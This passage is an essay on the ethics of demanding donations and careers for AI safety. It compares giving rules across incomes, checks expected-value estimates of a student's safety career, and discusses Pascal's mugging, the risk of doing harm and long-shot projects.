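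Aloyo's main objection is that giving a tenth is too demanding for some of the people it covers. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year, or $3,333 a month. In 2019 the median one-bedroom flat cost about $2,700 a month, and care for an infant averaged about $15,000 a year. The secretary also has to pay for student debt, food and transport, and a tenth of his pay would be another $333 a month. The example is harsher than Aloyo intended, since rent and child care alone come to $3,950 a month, $617 more than the secretary takes home. The secretary must already be living somewhere cheaper or sharing the cost. But the objection still holds if he is, because being able to save a little is morally significant for someone one illness away from financial ruin. Aloyo therefore thinks that asking for a tenth might violate even Singer's moderate principle.

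He adds that the exemption is too vague to use. "Most" of the top half could mean anything from just over a quarter of the population to nearly half. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how much spare money richer people feel they have, and so think that someone richer should do the giving. If the exemption is vague, they can all decide that it applies to them.

In his fairness objection, he compares the secretary with a surgeon who takes home $300,000 and spends $60,000 on basic living costs. After giving away a tenth, the surgeon still has $210,000 to spend or save as she likes. She would hardly notice the donation, while the secretary would have to rearrange his life to give the same share.

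Aloyo also objects that the principle is based on income and not wealth. Someone with $100 billion in property and an account that paid no interest would owe nothing. This is worse because past and present injustice helped create today's gaps in wealth. White Americans have on average about six times the wealth of Black Americans. Two colleagues on the same salary would owe the same tenth, even if only one has family money that would let them keep their home after losing their job.

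Aloyo proposes that, instead of a tenth, everyone should give at least the share of their wealth, time or other resources that they could very easily give up. He offers these bands of after-tax income only as an illustration.

| Band of yearly income after tax | Share of that band to give | Most the band can add |
|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 0% | $0 |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 10% | $2,500 |
| $75,000 to $150,000 | 20% | $15,000 |
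| Above $150,000 | 33.3% | No maximum |

The surgeon would give about $67,500 and keep about $232,500. Aloyo thinks the secretary might reasonably give nothing while he is paying for student debt and child care, or a few percent if he had no debt and shared a modest flat with a partner.

Under these bands, the parent owes nothing and the engineer owes about $34,200, or 17% of take-home pay. But the bands still depend only on income. If the engineer quit and lived on their $900,000 in savings, they would owe nothing, like Aloyo's billionaire. Aloyo says wealth should count but gives no rate for it.

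Singer's book describes an older rule that does count wealth. Muslims who own more than a minimum amount must give 2.5% of their wealth each year, though the rate varies with the type of asset. At that rate, the engineer would owe $22,500 on savings, and the parent would owe $350 on savings of $14,000, if that is above the minimum.

Singer's public standard suggests that Americans with adjusted gross incomes of $40,000 to $81,000 give 1%, rising to 50% for those with more than $53 million. The parent would owe about $500 a year, so although Singer and Aloyo disagree about whether the parent owes anything, they differ by only that amount. According to Aloyo, the scale comes to 6.6% for someone earning $300,000 before tax, which is probably close to the engineer's salary, so the engineer would owe nearly $20,000.

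Singer also mentions people who give a dollar for every dollar they spend on luxuries. This wouldn't be easy on the parent, though Singer says it is easy on people with low incomes. The parent has $6,000 left after essentials, so spending $3,000 on treats would mean giving away the other $3,000 and saving nothing.

Exempting people like the parent wouldn't reduce donations much. Singer calculates that if the top half of US taxpayers followed his scale, they would give $618 billion a year, of which only $48 billion would come from people earning less than $140,000. Aloyo similarly estimates that one billionaire giving away $1 billion would give as much as 250,000 secretaries each giving a tenth of their income. He concedes that "give a tenth" is easier to remember and might raise more in practice, and he knows of no study that tests this.

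### How much an equal percentage hurts

The best argument for giving the parent the same proportional duty is that equal percentages may be equally painful. Aloyo cites research suggesting that each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. If so, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of spending, and a 10% cut lowers it by the same amount for everyone:

ln(42,000) − ln(37,800) = ln(90,000) − ln(81,000) ≈ 0.105

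Losing $4,200 of spending hurts the parent as much as losing $9,000 hurts the engineer. This is awkward for Aloyo, because his evidence that the surgeon would stay happy also implies that a flat percentage is no harder on the secretary than on the surgeon.

The result changes if the value of an extra dollar falls faster than that as spending rises. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number called relative risk aversion. At 1, the logarithmic case, doubling someone's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to them. At 2, doubling it cuts the value to a quarter. Wellbeing can then be written as −1 divided by spending, and a 10% cut lowers it by about 0.111 divided by spending. The parent spends $42,000 and the engineer $90,000, so the same percentage cut hurts the parent about 2.1 times as much. The engineer would have to cut spending by 19%, or about $17,300, to lose as much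 wellbeing as the parent loses from a 10% cut.

Even in the logarithmic case, a dollar matters about 2.1 times as much to the parent as to the engineer, and if relative risk aversion is 2, it matters about 4.6 times as much. This is a reason to ask the engineer first, because raising a given sum from the engineer causes less hardship than raising it from the parent.

Both formulas also assume that people can cut any part of their spending, but the parent can't. A 10% cut is $4,200, but only $4,000 of the parent's spending is non-essential. The cut would remove every treat and school trip and still take $200 from food or rent.

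Giving away a tenth of pay is different from cutting spending by a tenth, and this widens the gap between the engineer and the parent. The engineer can give the whole tenth by saving less, without changing daily life. If the parent gave $4,400 and kept spending as before, the parent's savings would shrink by $2,400 a year and run out in just under six years. According to Aloyo, MacAskill and colleagues estimate that having 10% less income lowers the average American's happiness by about 0.1 points out of ten. But that estimate comes from comparing different people, not from studying people who gave money away, and losing money tends to feel worse than never having had it.

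Financial slack is a better basis than income for comparing sacrifices. If the parent gives 1% of their pay, that $440 is 22% of the money they have left over. The engineer's 10% is only 18% of theirs, so by this measure the parent's sacrifice is slightly bigger.

I think this is enough to reject the claim that the parent owes the same percentage.

 It leaves open whether they owe a smaller amount or nothing.

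### Luck in circumstances

How much money someone can spare depends heavily on luck. Philosophers call it moral luck when praise, blame or duty depends on things outside a person's control. If people's duties depend on what they can spare, two people who care equally about AI risk can owe very different amounts because of events neither of them chose.

Inherited wealth is the clearest case. A graduate who inherited $100,000 from their grandparents can spend a year learning to do research, while one with $6,000 has to find paid work within months. Berkey (2024), in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations*, argues that well-off people have obligations because they benefit from injustice, and that giving to effective charities is often among the best ways to meet them. On this view, the heir would owe more if the money came from an unjust source. But Berkey is writing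 about obligations to people in severe poverty, and paying for AI safety research wouldn't obviously meet those obligations, even if the research protected people in poverty along with everyone else.

The country someone is born in affects their pay and their access to AI safety work, since the leading AI companies are in a handful of cities. Illness can take away time as well as money. Someone who is exhausted after a normal working day may be unable to volunteer in the evenings, even on a good salary.

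Immigration status can matter more than savings. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If the engineer held one, they would have to leave within about two months without a new sponsor or status, even with enough savings for ten years. They could also lose their right to live in the country if they were arrested at a protest, while a citizen might only pay a fine.

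Timing is another kind of luck. One cybersecurity worker had wanted to work on AI risk since 2015, but decided to build a career and save some money first. They quit in autumn 2022 with a grant to retrain, and ChatGPT came out two months later. Interest in the field surged, and by their account the organisations that rejected them usually mentioned 400 to 700 applicants for each job. They believed starting a year earlier would have made everything far easier. This is one person's story, and they can't know how an earlier start would have gone, but it shows how a sensible decision to save first can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have been expected to foresee.

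People with little money also risk more when they turn down work at AI companies. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works on alignment at an AI company, told worried young readers that they would most likely be fine and should spend most of their time acting on that assumption. A young reader answered that this was much easier to believe with a professor's savings and a well-paid job in the industry. The reader added that people without either give up security as well as prestige when they refuse to work on making AI more capable. Another commenter said that most people can't afford to prepare for several futures at once. Barak accepted that he was materially comfortable, but replied that nobody is safe from a true existential risk.

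Both sides have a point, because the engineer's $900,000 would be useless if AI killed everyone but very useful if AI made software jobs scarce and everyone lived. The graduate would most regret having spent the last $6,000 in that second future. These comments describe how the choice feels to a few people who post on one forum, so they can't show how common the problem is.

It seems right that luck affects how much people owe, but not how much credit they get for giving. The parent who gives $440 may care just as much as the engineer who gives $34,200, and may well be giving up more. Someone who inherited their spare money can't refuse to help on the grounds that they never asked for it, just as the passer-by at the pond can't refuse because they never asked to be there.

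Effective altruists have made luck matter more by putting more weight on careers. The blog post *Increasing Demandingness in EA* contrasts the older norm, that someone who gives 10% is doing their part, with newer advice to build a career around an important problem. It suggests that a career could have roughly 300 times the impact of that donation. Someone on a modest income can give 1% without much trouble, but they may not be able to afford the months of training that changing careers requires. The post also notes that pay at effective altruist organisations has risen, so people who do get jobs there may sacrifice little or nothing.

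### Contributions that cost very little

Hardly anyone is too poor to spend ten minutes writing to their representative, volunteer for an hour, or give a few dollars. Aloyo's rule covers these small contributions too. He suggests that a working-class person in Philadelphia could help an effective organisation raise funds instead of giving money.

Giving What We Can's *How do I calculate my pledge if I'm unemployed?* explains that its pledges require nothing from people who aren't earning, but that those able to give usually give at least 1% of their spending money. *Is there a pledge for students?*, also from Giving What We Can, suggests the same for students. For the graduate living alone, that is $15 a month, which would shorten a four-month runway by about a day. For the graduate living with family, it is $5 a month.

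Plant treats 1% as the least that a decent person gives. The parent and the graduate can afford that, but it doesn't follow that they owe it to AI safety. Under Scheffler's personal prerogative, whether a donation is required depends on the ratio between its cost and the good it does, so a small donation isn't required merely because it is small. When people could count their own interests 1,000 times as much as other people's, the engineer had to give to any charity that saves a life for less than $10,000. If a dollar matters 2.1 times as much to the parent as to the engineer, the parent's threshold is about $4,700. If it matters 4.6 times as much, the threshold is about $2,200. The best global health charities save a life for around $5,000, so the parent may decline in both cases, though only narrowly in the first. The parent may certainly decline to fund AI safety at the invented rate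 of $25,000 per life.

Estimates of a fair share range from almost nothing to more than the parent can spare. Shulman and Thornley's upper figure for AI safety and governance was about $30 per American over ten years, or $3 a year, which the parent could easily pay. Jones's 5% would be $2,200 a year, more than the parent has left over. If people divided the cost according to how much money they had to spare, the parent would owe much less than 5% under either estimate.

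Writing to a representative is different, because the parent's letter needn't count for less than the engineer's. Each is a constituent with one vote, although politicians may well listen more to people who fund their campaigns. Ten minutes of the parent's time is worth about $3.70 at their wage. On the same assumptions as before, the parent has to write if the letter would lower the chance of human extinction by more than about one in ten trillion (if a dollar matters 2.1 times as much to them as to the engineer) or one in five trillion (if it matters 4.6 times as much). Nobody can tell whether a letter would lower the chance by that much. It might do nothing, or it might support a bad law.

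Volunteering can take more money and time than it seems to. The parent may have to pay for child care while volunteering, and a small organisation may spend longer explaining a task than the volunteer spends doing it. Regular help with something simple, such as checking a mailing list every month, avoids most of the second problem.

The strongest objection to requiring even a ten-minute letter about AI safety is that campaigners against nuclear war, pandemics, malaria and climate change could all ask for one too, and 50 such letters would take more than eight hours. If we add up sacrifices over a lifetime, as Cullity suggests, the parent may owe some modest amount of help over the years and still be free to choose where it goes. If they spend their one free evening a month volunteering at a food bank, they have done nothing wrong by leaving AI safety to someone else.

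## Estimating what one person's contribution would change

The one-in-a-billion chance that the engineer's unpaid year would prevent human extinction was an invented figure. Jones's figures for national spending can't replace it, because they cover everybody's effort together. An estimate for one person multiplies four numbers:

expected lives saved = P × R × N × L

P is the chance of an AI catastrophe, R is the share of that chance that one more worker would remove, N is the chance that nobody else would have done the work, and L is the number of people at stake. The chance that this worker averts a catastrophe is P × R × N, which is always far smaller than P, the number people usually argue about.

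### A student's calculation

Hazem (2026) estimated a number for each of these in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between safety research and founding a company to earn money to donate, and tried to make cautious assumptions throughout.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Credited by mistake to a forecasting group |
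| Cut in that risk from each doubling of research effort | 5% | A forum comment that suggested 5–10% |
| The student's output before AGI arrives | 1.7 researcher-years | Data on Norwegian academics |
| The whole field's output | 15,000 researcher-years | No source given |
| Chance that nobody else would do the work | 30% | A guess |
| People at stake | 90 billion | UN birth figures and two guesses |
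| Cost of saving a life by donating | $5,400 | GiveWell's figures, adjusted for AI |

The student will graduate in 2029 and expects AGI around 2033, which leaves 3.6 working years. At Norwegian universities, the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output, so on average they produced 0.30 times as much as the overall mean. Hazem uses that 0.30 for a beginner's first two years and 0.70 for the remaining 1.6, which comes to about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work.

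The 90 billion includes future generations. About 3.3 billion people are born in each generation. Hazem assumes a 2% chance per generation that humanity dies out for some reason other than AI, which gives 165 billion future people on average. Hazem halves that because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds the eight billion people alive today to get roughly 90 billion.

The last row lets readers compare research with giving. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, estimates that saving a life costs $3,000 to $5,500. Hazem starts from $4,000 and raises it to $5,400, because a child saved from malaria might have been fine anyway if AI soon ends poverty, and would gain only a couple of years if AI kills everyone.

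With these inputs, Hazem reports that the career is worth $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, and that a donor would have to give $5.1 million a year to match it.

### Checking the arithmetic

Doubling the field's effort would take another 15,000 researcher-years, so the student's 1.7 is about one part in 6,100 of a doubling.

R = 0.05 × log₂(1 + 1.7 / 15,000) ≈ 0.0000082

P × R × N = 0.0075 × 0.0000082 × 0.30 ≈ 1 in 54 million

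1 in 54 million × 90 billion people ≈ 1,650 lives

1,650 lives × $5,400 ≈ $9 million

The published inputs don't explain why Hazem got $13.6 million. According to the post, a single gift in mid-career would have to be $18.4 million. $13.6 million is 74% of that, and $4,000 is also 74% of $5,400, so the $13.6 million probably values each life at $4,000. That makes it equivalent to 3,400 lives, which widens the gap. In a comment under the post, Hazem also gives the effect of a doubling as 7%, which would raise 1,650 lives to about 2,300. The rest of the difference is unexplained.

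A factor of two hardly matters to the student's choice, since $9 million over 3.6 years is still $2.5 million a year, more than almost any founder gives away. The 0.75% is a bigger problem. It was credited to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member pointed out that the group's figure was 25%. At 25%, the chance of averting a catastrophe rises to about 1 in 1.6 million. Hazem had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to find sources and couldn't remember where 0.75% came from. The post now carries a warning that other numbers are probably wrong too, and Hazem endorses it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions lead to.

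The estimate also depends heavily on whether future people count. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the career saves about 147 lives, and a donor could save as many by giving around $220,000 a year. The graduate could not afford that, but it is only twice what the engineer has left over each year.

If Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research in 2027, a student who graduates in 2029 may be too late to contribute anything.

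### Inputs that nobody has measured

The next table shows how the chance that this career averts a catastrophe changes with the risk and the effect of a doubling, with the other inputs held fixed. The lowest risk, 0.38%, is superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 in a tournament that Hazem cites.

| Chance of catastrophe | 1% cut per doubling | 5% cut per doubling | 10% cut per doubling |
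|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1 in 540 million | 1 in 107 million | 1 in 54 million |
| 0.75% | 1 in 270 million | 1 in 54 million | 1 in 27 million |
| 2% | 1 in 102 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 50% | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 410,000 |

People have forecast the risk, and some of them have track records, but the effect of a doubling has no such support. Hazem found no measurement of it, and it could be close to zero if research on today's systems turns out to be useless for more capable ones. The 30% and the chance of humanity dying out for other reasons are also guesses. The size of the field is easier to check, but estimates still vary. Hazem counts about 1,100 people, while Todd says only that thousands, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. If the field's total output were three times as large,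 every chance in the table would be a third as large.

The idea of a fixed cut per doubling came from comments on an earlier model, which Jordan Taylor published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. Taylor took the chance that the whole field would avert disaster and divided it by the number of people in the field. A commenter objected that this gives the average person's share, and that one more person adds less than the average, because 500 researchers should have well over half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. Under the doubling rule, going from 7,500 researcher-years to 15,000 removes 5% of the risk, and it takes another 15,000 to remove 5% of what remains. Taylor added a correction, but the results were still more optimistic than Hazem's, partly because Taylor counted many more future people.

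Other estimates differ widely. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures careers in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million cut in existential risk. It assumes that the risk is above 20% and that only 350 people work in the field. If a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns, one more career averts 49 microdooms, about 2,700 times the result from the student's inputs. In another version of the post's estimate, a tenth of the people have 90% of the impact. The average career then averts 286 microdooms but the median career only 31, so the lower figure fits anyone with evidence that they would be an ordinary researcher.

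*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a cautious case in which 10,000 researchers work for 20 years for a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, and each saves about one life per year of work. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years for a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%, and each saves a life every five minutes of work. The two results differ about 25,000-fold, and one person produced both in a couple of hours. In the cautious case, the engineer would save more lives by keeping the job and giving a tenth of their pay to GiveWell's charities.

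A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* cites an argument that Holden Karnofsky made in 2011, when he worked at GiveWell, against taking estimates like these literally. The less reliable an estimate is, the more a person should adjust it towards what they would have guessed without it. Suppose the student would have guessed that a good career saves 100 lives, give or take a factor of ten, and treats the 1,650 as uncertain by a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the earlier guess then gets four times the weight of the 1,650, and the combined estimate is about 175 lives. Both margins are invented, but any margins that reflect how little anyone knows would shrink the 1,650 a lot.

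Better research may not narrow the range quickly. Claire Zabel, commenting on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, noted that estimates in AI safety go out of date fast. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its influence after an election. GiveWell relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

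### Whether someone else would have done the work

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. Hazem argues that newcomers aren't fully replaceable because applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of people who end up doing research grows only 1.25-fold. These figures look more like evidence that newcomers are replaceable, since a programme with far more applicants than places can fill any place that one person turns down.

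But someone who is replaceable in a particular job can still add to the field. Suppose the graduate gets a research post, and the runner-up would have done the job 90% as well. If the runner-up gives up on AI safety, the field gains only a tenth of a researcher. If the runner-up finds other safety work worth half as much as the graduate's, the field gains 0.6 of a researcher, because it has 1.5 researchers' worth of output instead of 0.9. The graduate's N is therefore 10% or 60%, depending on what the runner-up does next. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues more generally that people can't estimate their own impact without modelling who else is available and willing.

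How much one person's contribution changes also depends on the kind of work. An AI company has commercial reasons to stop its products from breaking into other firms' systems, so it would probably hire someone else to work on this if one applicant dropped out. Few companies would make money from research on how to verify an international treaty on AI, so a person who leaves that work may not be replaced.

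The engineer could also pay for another researcher's work. Suppose $150,000 covers a year of an average researcher's time, including overheads. The engineer's spare $110,000 would then buy about 0.73 researcher-years, whereas the engineer's own first year in the field would count as 0.30. Donating would achieve more than twice as much and leave the engineer with $900,000 in savings instead of $810,000. Hazem's productivity figure rises to 0.80 from the fifth year, so the engineer would overtake the donation only by staying in the field for many years. This comparison assumes that good researchers are short of funding and that no other donor would have stepped in.

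### Small chances and Pascal's mugging

Some people would rather ignore a chance as small as 1 in 54 million. They call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, a case where a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify a real sacrifice. Others commonly reply that it can't be one because the risk of catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026) disagrees with both sides in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

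Whether a sacrifice is worth making depends on the chance that it makes a difference, not just on the size of the risk. Thornley imagines that at the end of time God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger is almost certainly lying. Similarly, the engineer can't decide whether to quit just from Hubinger's estimate that the risk is above 10%. Even at a risk of 50%, every chance in the table is below 1 in 400,000.

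Thornley still thinks most readers' chances are high enough to take seriously, since a reader is only about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That doesn't establish much, because everyone else is about as close to those people and most have never changed a president's mind.

Ordinary safety work is a better defence of acting on small chances. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more, because people act on such chances all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer. Pilots train for engine failure even though hardly any of them will ever need the training. The post suggests that one in ten billion might reasonably count as a Pascal's mugging, and the student's 1 in 54 million lies between that and one in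 a million.

Voting is a closer comparison. If n people vote, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly between 1/n and 10/n, so with 100 million voters it is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. If the better party's victory would be worth $100 to each of 330 million people, it would be worth $33 billion. At odds of 1 in 54 million, a vote is then worth about $600 to the country, which seems a good reason to spend an hour at the polling station. If so, the student can't dismiss the career just because its odds of making a difference are similarly low. But the student would be giving up years instead of an hour, so an error in the estimate would matter much more.

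One reply to *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* is that people who mention the high risk are usually talking about what a government should do, and the odds are very different at that scale. On the student's inputs, doubling the whole field's effort would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of averting a catastrophe. If each researcher-year costs $150,000, the doubling would cost $2.25 billion and save three million people alive today on average, or one for every $750. Another reply is that when many small contributions would add up to a large change, it is absurd for each person to ignore their own, because then nobody would act. This is a strong argument for funding the field, but a weaker one for the student joining it, because the field will keep growing either way.

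A commenter on "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" identified a weakness in the comparison with voting. Anyone can estimate the odds of casting a deciding vote from the number of voters and how close the race is, without being wildly wrong. The commenter would act on even a one-in-a-trillion chance if the evidence for it were that good, but would heavily discount a chance that someone had more or less made up. A second commenter described estimating the value of a year of safety work from five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, the result could easily be about 170 times too high or too low. For the student, that gives a range from about 1 in 300,000, which is similar to the odds of emergencies that pilots train for, to 1 in 9 billion, which is close to the odds in a Pascal's mugging.

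### The chance of doing harm

All of these figures leave out the possibility that the work makes a catastrophe more likely. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's post, called this the biggest thing missing from the model. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that work on today's systems may crowd out research that matters more. In another comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that all of the difficulty is in making the effect positive, because even worthless research distracts people and exaggerated results give false hope. Preventing small accidents could also backfire if visible accidents persuade governments to act.

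If the work helps with probability q, the net effect is

q × benefit − (1 − q) × harm

When the benefit and the harm are the same size, this equals the benefit multiplied by 2q − 1. For the student's career, it gives these results.

| Chance that the work helps | Net chance of averting catastrophe | Net lives saved | Donations needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 54 million | 1,650 | $2.5 million a year |
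| 90% | 1 in 68 million | 1,320 | $2 million a year |
| 60% | 1 in 270 million | 330 | $500,000 a year |
| 51% | 1 in 2.7 billion | 33 | $50,000 a year |

A 10% chance of harm makes little difference, but a 49% chance cancels nearly all of the benefit. The engineer could then do more good by keeping the job and giving $50,000 a year to GiveWell's charities. If the harm would be twice as large as the benefit, the work is worth doing only if it is more than two-thirds likely to help.

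Some experienced people think the true figure is near the bottom of the table. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* quotes Karnofsky as thinking the odds are "worse than 51/49" for attempts to influence something this big, though he allowed that 60/40 could be reasonable for someone with a narrower aim. He still considers AI safety a great cause and works on it, accepting that his overall effect may be negative. Jesse Clifton, by contrast, stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025, for what the post describes as similar reasons.

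Karnofsky's odds don't carry over directly to the student, because he was talking about people who hope for a very large effect, and a small percentage of such an effect can still be a lot. The 5% per doubling may also already be a net figure, if the person who suggested it was thinking of the field as a whole, including harmful projects. Subtracting the harm again would then count it twice.

Hard work and success don't protect against this. The same post describes "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding but does nothing about the risk, or makes it worse. A safety project like this can keep going for years, whereas a company that sells something useless eventually runs out of customers. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model whose default settings give a small AI misalignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, according to a comment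 by Mo Putera on Hazem's post. In the model, any effect has a 70% chance of being good, so the project has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm.

Dickens advises that nobody should start a career in AI safety until they can explain why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. Spending a month working this out seems better than spending it refining the other inputs, because moving from 51% to 60% confidence multiplies the net benefit by ten. A bookkeeper or fundraiser has to ask the same question about their employer, since helping a harmful project is harmful too.

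### Whether a larger benefit means a larger duty

Scheffler's prerogative lets people give their own interests extra weight. If they may count them 1,000 times over, the engineer must take an unpaid year if it would save more than 20 lives on average. With the student's inputs and a beginner's productivity, the year would save about 26 of the people alive today, so the engineer must take it. If the risk is 0.38% instead of 0.75%, the year would save 13, and the engineer doesn't have to take it.

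The parent can't afford the year whatever it would achieve, but whether the parent has to donate also depends on the estimate. With the student's inputs and a cost of $150,000 per researcher-year, a donor would save a life for about $1,700. The parent's threshold was between $2,200 and $4,700 per life, so the parent has to give. If each doubling cuts the risk by 1% instead of 5%, the cost rises to about $8,700 per life and the parent may decline.

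Singer would probably accept that duties depend on such estimates, since his principle is about what people can prevent. Each person would then have to act on their honest estimate. But a conscientious engineer who works out the odds might then have to quit, while a colleague who never thought about AI risk escapes blame. An engineer who suspected this would have a reason to avoid working out the odds.

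The aircraft mechanic's duty doesn't vary like this, because crash records show what skipped checks lead to. The engineer has no comparable records. We can reasonably blame someone for ignoring a danger that both we and they can see, but it is much harder to justify blaming the engineer for using 0.38% instead of 0.75%, or for doubting a number from a forum comment.

For most people, then, a larger estimate is a stronger reason to choose AI safety but doesn't increase how much they owe. This fits views that limit how much people owe, such as Murphy's fair share or Cullity's lifetime total. If the engineer owes $20,000 a year to something effective, the estimate helps determine whether that money should go to AI safety or to GiveWell's charities.

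The benefit can still create a duty when the evidence for it is solid and the person is unusually well placed. Suppose an employee of an AI company finds test results showing that a system about to be released will help users make a dangerous virus, and nobody else has noticed. The employee then has a large chance of making a difference, and that chance depends little on forecasts for 2100. The employee has to report the results, even if doing so is likely to lose them a promotion.

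## When many unlikely attempts are worth making, and who should pay for the failures

A researcher can spend a year on a method that turns out not to work, or a campaigner on a bill that never gets a vote. Most people who take up AI safety work have to decide whether to start a project knowing that it may well fail like this.

The usual case for attempting something unlikely to succeed depends on risk neutrality, which means valuing a gamble by its average result, however widely the outcomes vary. A risk-neutral person values a 1% chance of saving 200 lives the same as saving two lives for certain.

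### Why lives differ from money

Few people are risk-neutral about their own money, and for good reason. *Salary or startup*, which Carl Shulman wrote for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in January 2012, follows Sam, a Google engineer tempted to start a company. It uses figures from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who had tracked thousands of American startups with venture capital funding. About two-thirds of the founding teams ended up with shares worth less than $1 million, but a few did so well that the average was $9.2 million.

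That average overstates what the chance is worth to Sam, because his tenth million would improve his life much less than his first. Hall and Woodward calculated the sure payment that would be as good as the gamble. If relative risk aversion is 1, meaning that doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, the payment is $2 million. If risk aversion is 2, the payment is $900,000, less than a tenth of the average.

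Most of this discount disappears for money that Sam plans to give away. A tenth vaccine helps the child who gets it as much as the first helped another child, so a 1 in 10 chance of donating $10,000 is about as good as donating $1,000 for certain. Shulman suggests that Sam could keep his own spending modest and promise to give away, for example, half of anything he makes above $10 million.

80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* applies the same reasoning to careers. Someone who could either take a one-in-ten chance of saving 200 people or be 90% sure of saving ten should take the long shot, because it saves 20 lives on average and the safer option saves only nine. The article also argues that too few people take on long shots. An official who funds five failures in a row will probably lose their job, even if all five were worth trying, so officials tend to fund safer projects.

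A donor can be risk-neutral about lives without being risk-neutral about charitable money, because a cause can run out of good ways to spend it. 80,000 Hours thinks it reasonable to give up a guaranteed $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but has doubts about giving up a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. Those doubts are too mild, because the gamble is also worth $2 billion on average, which makes it the worse choice if later billions do even slightly less good than earlier ones.

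People who repeatedly stake everything also tend to end up with nothing. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Someone who starts with $1 and bets all they have ten times in a row will end up with $6.19 on average, but has only a 0.6% chance of having anything left. For similar reasons, 80,000 Hours advises people to protect their health, reputation and finances before they aim high, so that they can fail and try again.

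### Two hundred attempts at 1%

Suppose 200 people each spend a year looking for a way to check whether an AI system is hiding its aims. Each has a 1% chance of finding a method that works, and one working method is enough. Each also has a 0.2% chance of doing serious harm, perhaps because a company relies on a method that only seems to work and releases a dangerous system. These figures are invented, and a project's chance of averting a catastrophe is much lower than its 1% chance of working.

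If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

and the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

| Attempts | At least one works | Added by the last attempt | At least one does harm | Added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.00 points | 0.2% | 0.20 points |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 points | 2% | 0.20 points |
| 50 | 39% | 0.61 points | 10% | 0.18 points |
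| 100 | 63% | 0.37 points | 18% | 0.16 points |
| 200 | 87% | 0.14 points | 33% | 0.13 points |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 points | 63% | 0.07 points |

An 87% chance of success is very good for a group whose members will nearly all fail. But the 200th person adds only 0.14 percentage points to it, about a seventh of what the first person added, because someone else has probably succeeded already. Each additional attempt at the same goal is therefore worth less, even though saving a life is worth just as much however many others have been saved.

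The chance of harm grows more steadily than the chance of success. By the 200th attempt, one more person adds about as much to one as to the other. If harm would be as bad as success would be good, everyone after that makes things worse on average, even though each of them is five times as likely to succeed as to do harm. If harm would be twice as bad, recruitment should stop at about 114 people.

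Whether the attempts are independent matters even more than how many there are. If all 200 people rely on the same idea, and that idea has a 1% chance of being right, they all succeed or all fail together, so the chance of success stays at 1% however many try.

Real projects are likely to fall in between. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being right, and if it is right, each attempt to use it has a 10% chance of working. One attempt still has a 1% chance. But the chance that at least one of 200 attempts works is only 10%, and the first 22 alone have a 9% chance. If the 200 attempts were split evenly among ten unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one worked would be 60%.

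So the graduate should ask how many people are already trying a project, as well as whether it has a 1% chance of success. If 199 people are already trying it, the graduate could do several times as much good by pursuing a less popular idea with slightly worse odds. This is hard in a small field, where people read the same forums and apply to the same funders, so they tend to find the same ideas promising.

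### The demand to take a likely failure

The 87% figure applies to the group as a whole. Each member still has a 99% chance of failing, and someone who spends a 40-year career on ten such projects has a 90% chance of retiring without a success.

A common reply to the demandingness objection is that altruists get excitement and a sense of fulfilment in return for their sacrifices. Long (2018) starts from this reply in *Demanding gambles* and, according to the EA Forum's page on demandingness, argues that a requirement to work on high-risk, high-reward causes makes an additional and different type of demand. For example, someone who spends money on a method that doesn't work can't take comfort in having saved a child, as they might have if they had spent the same amount on bednets.

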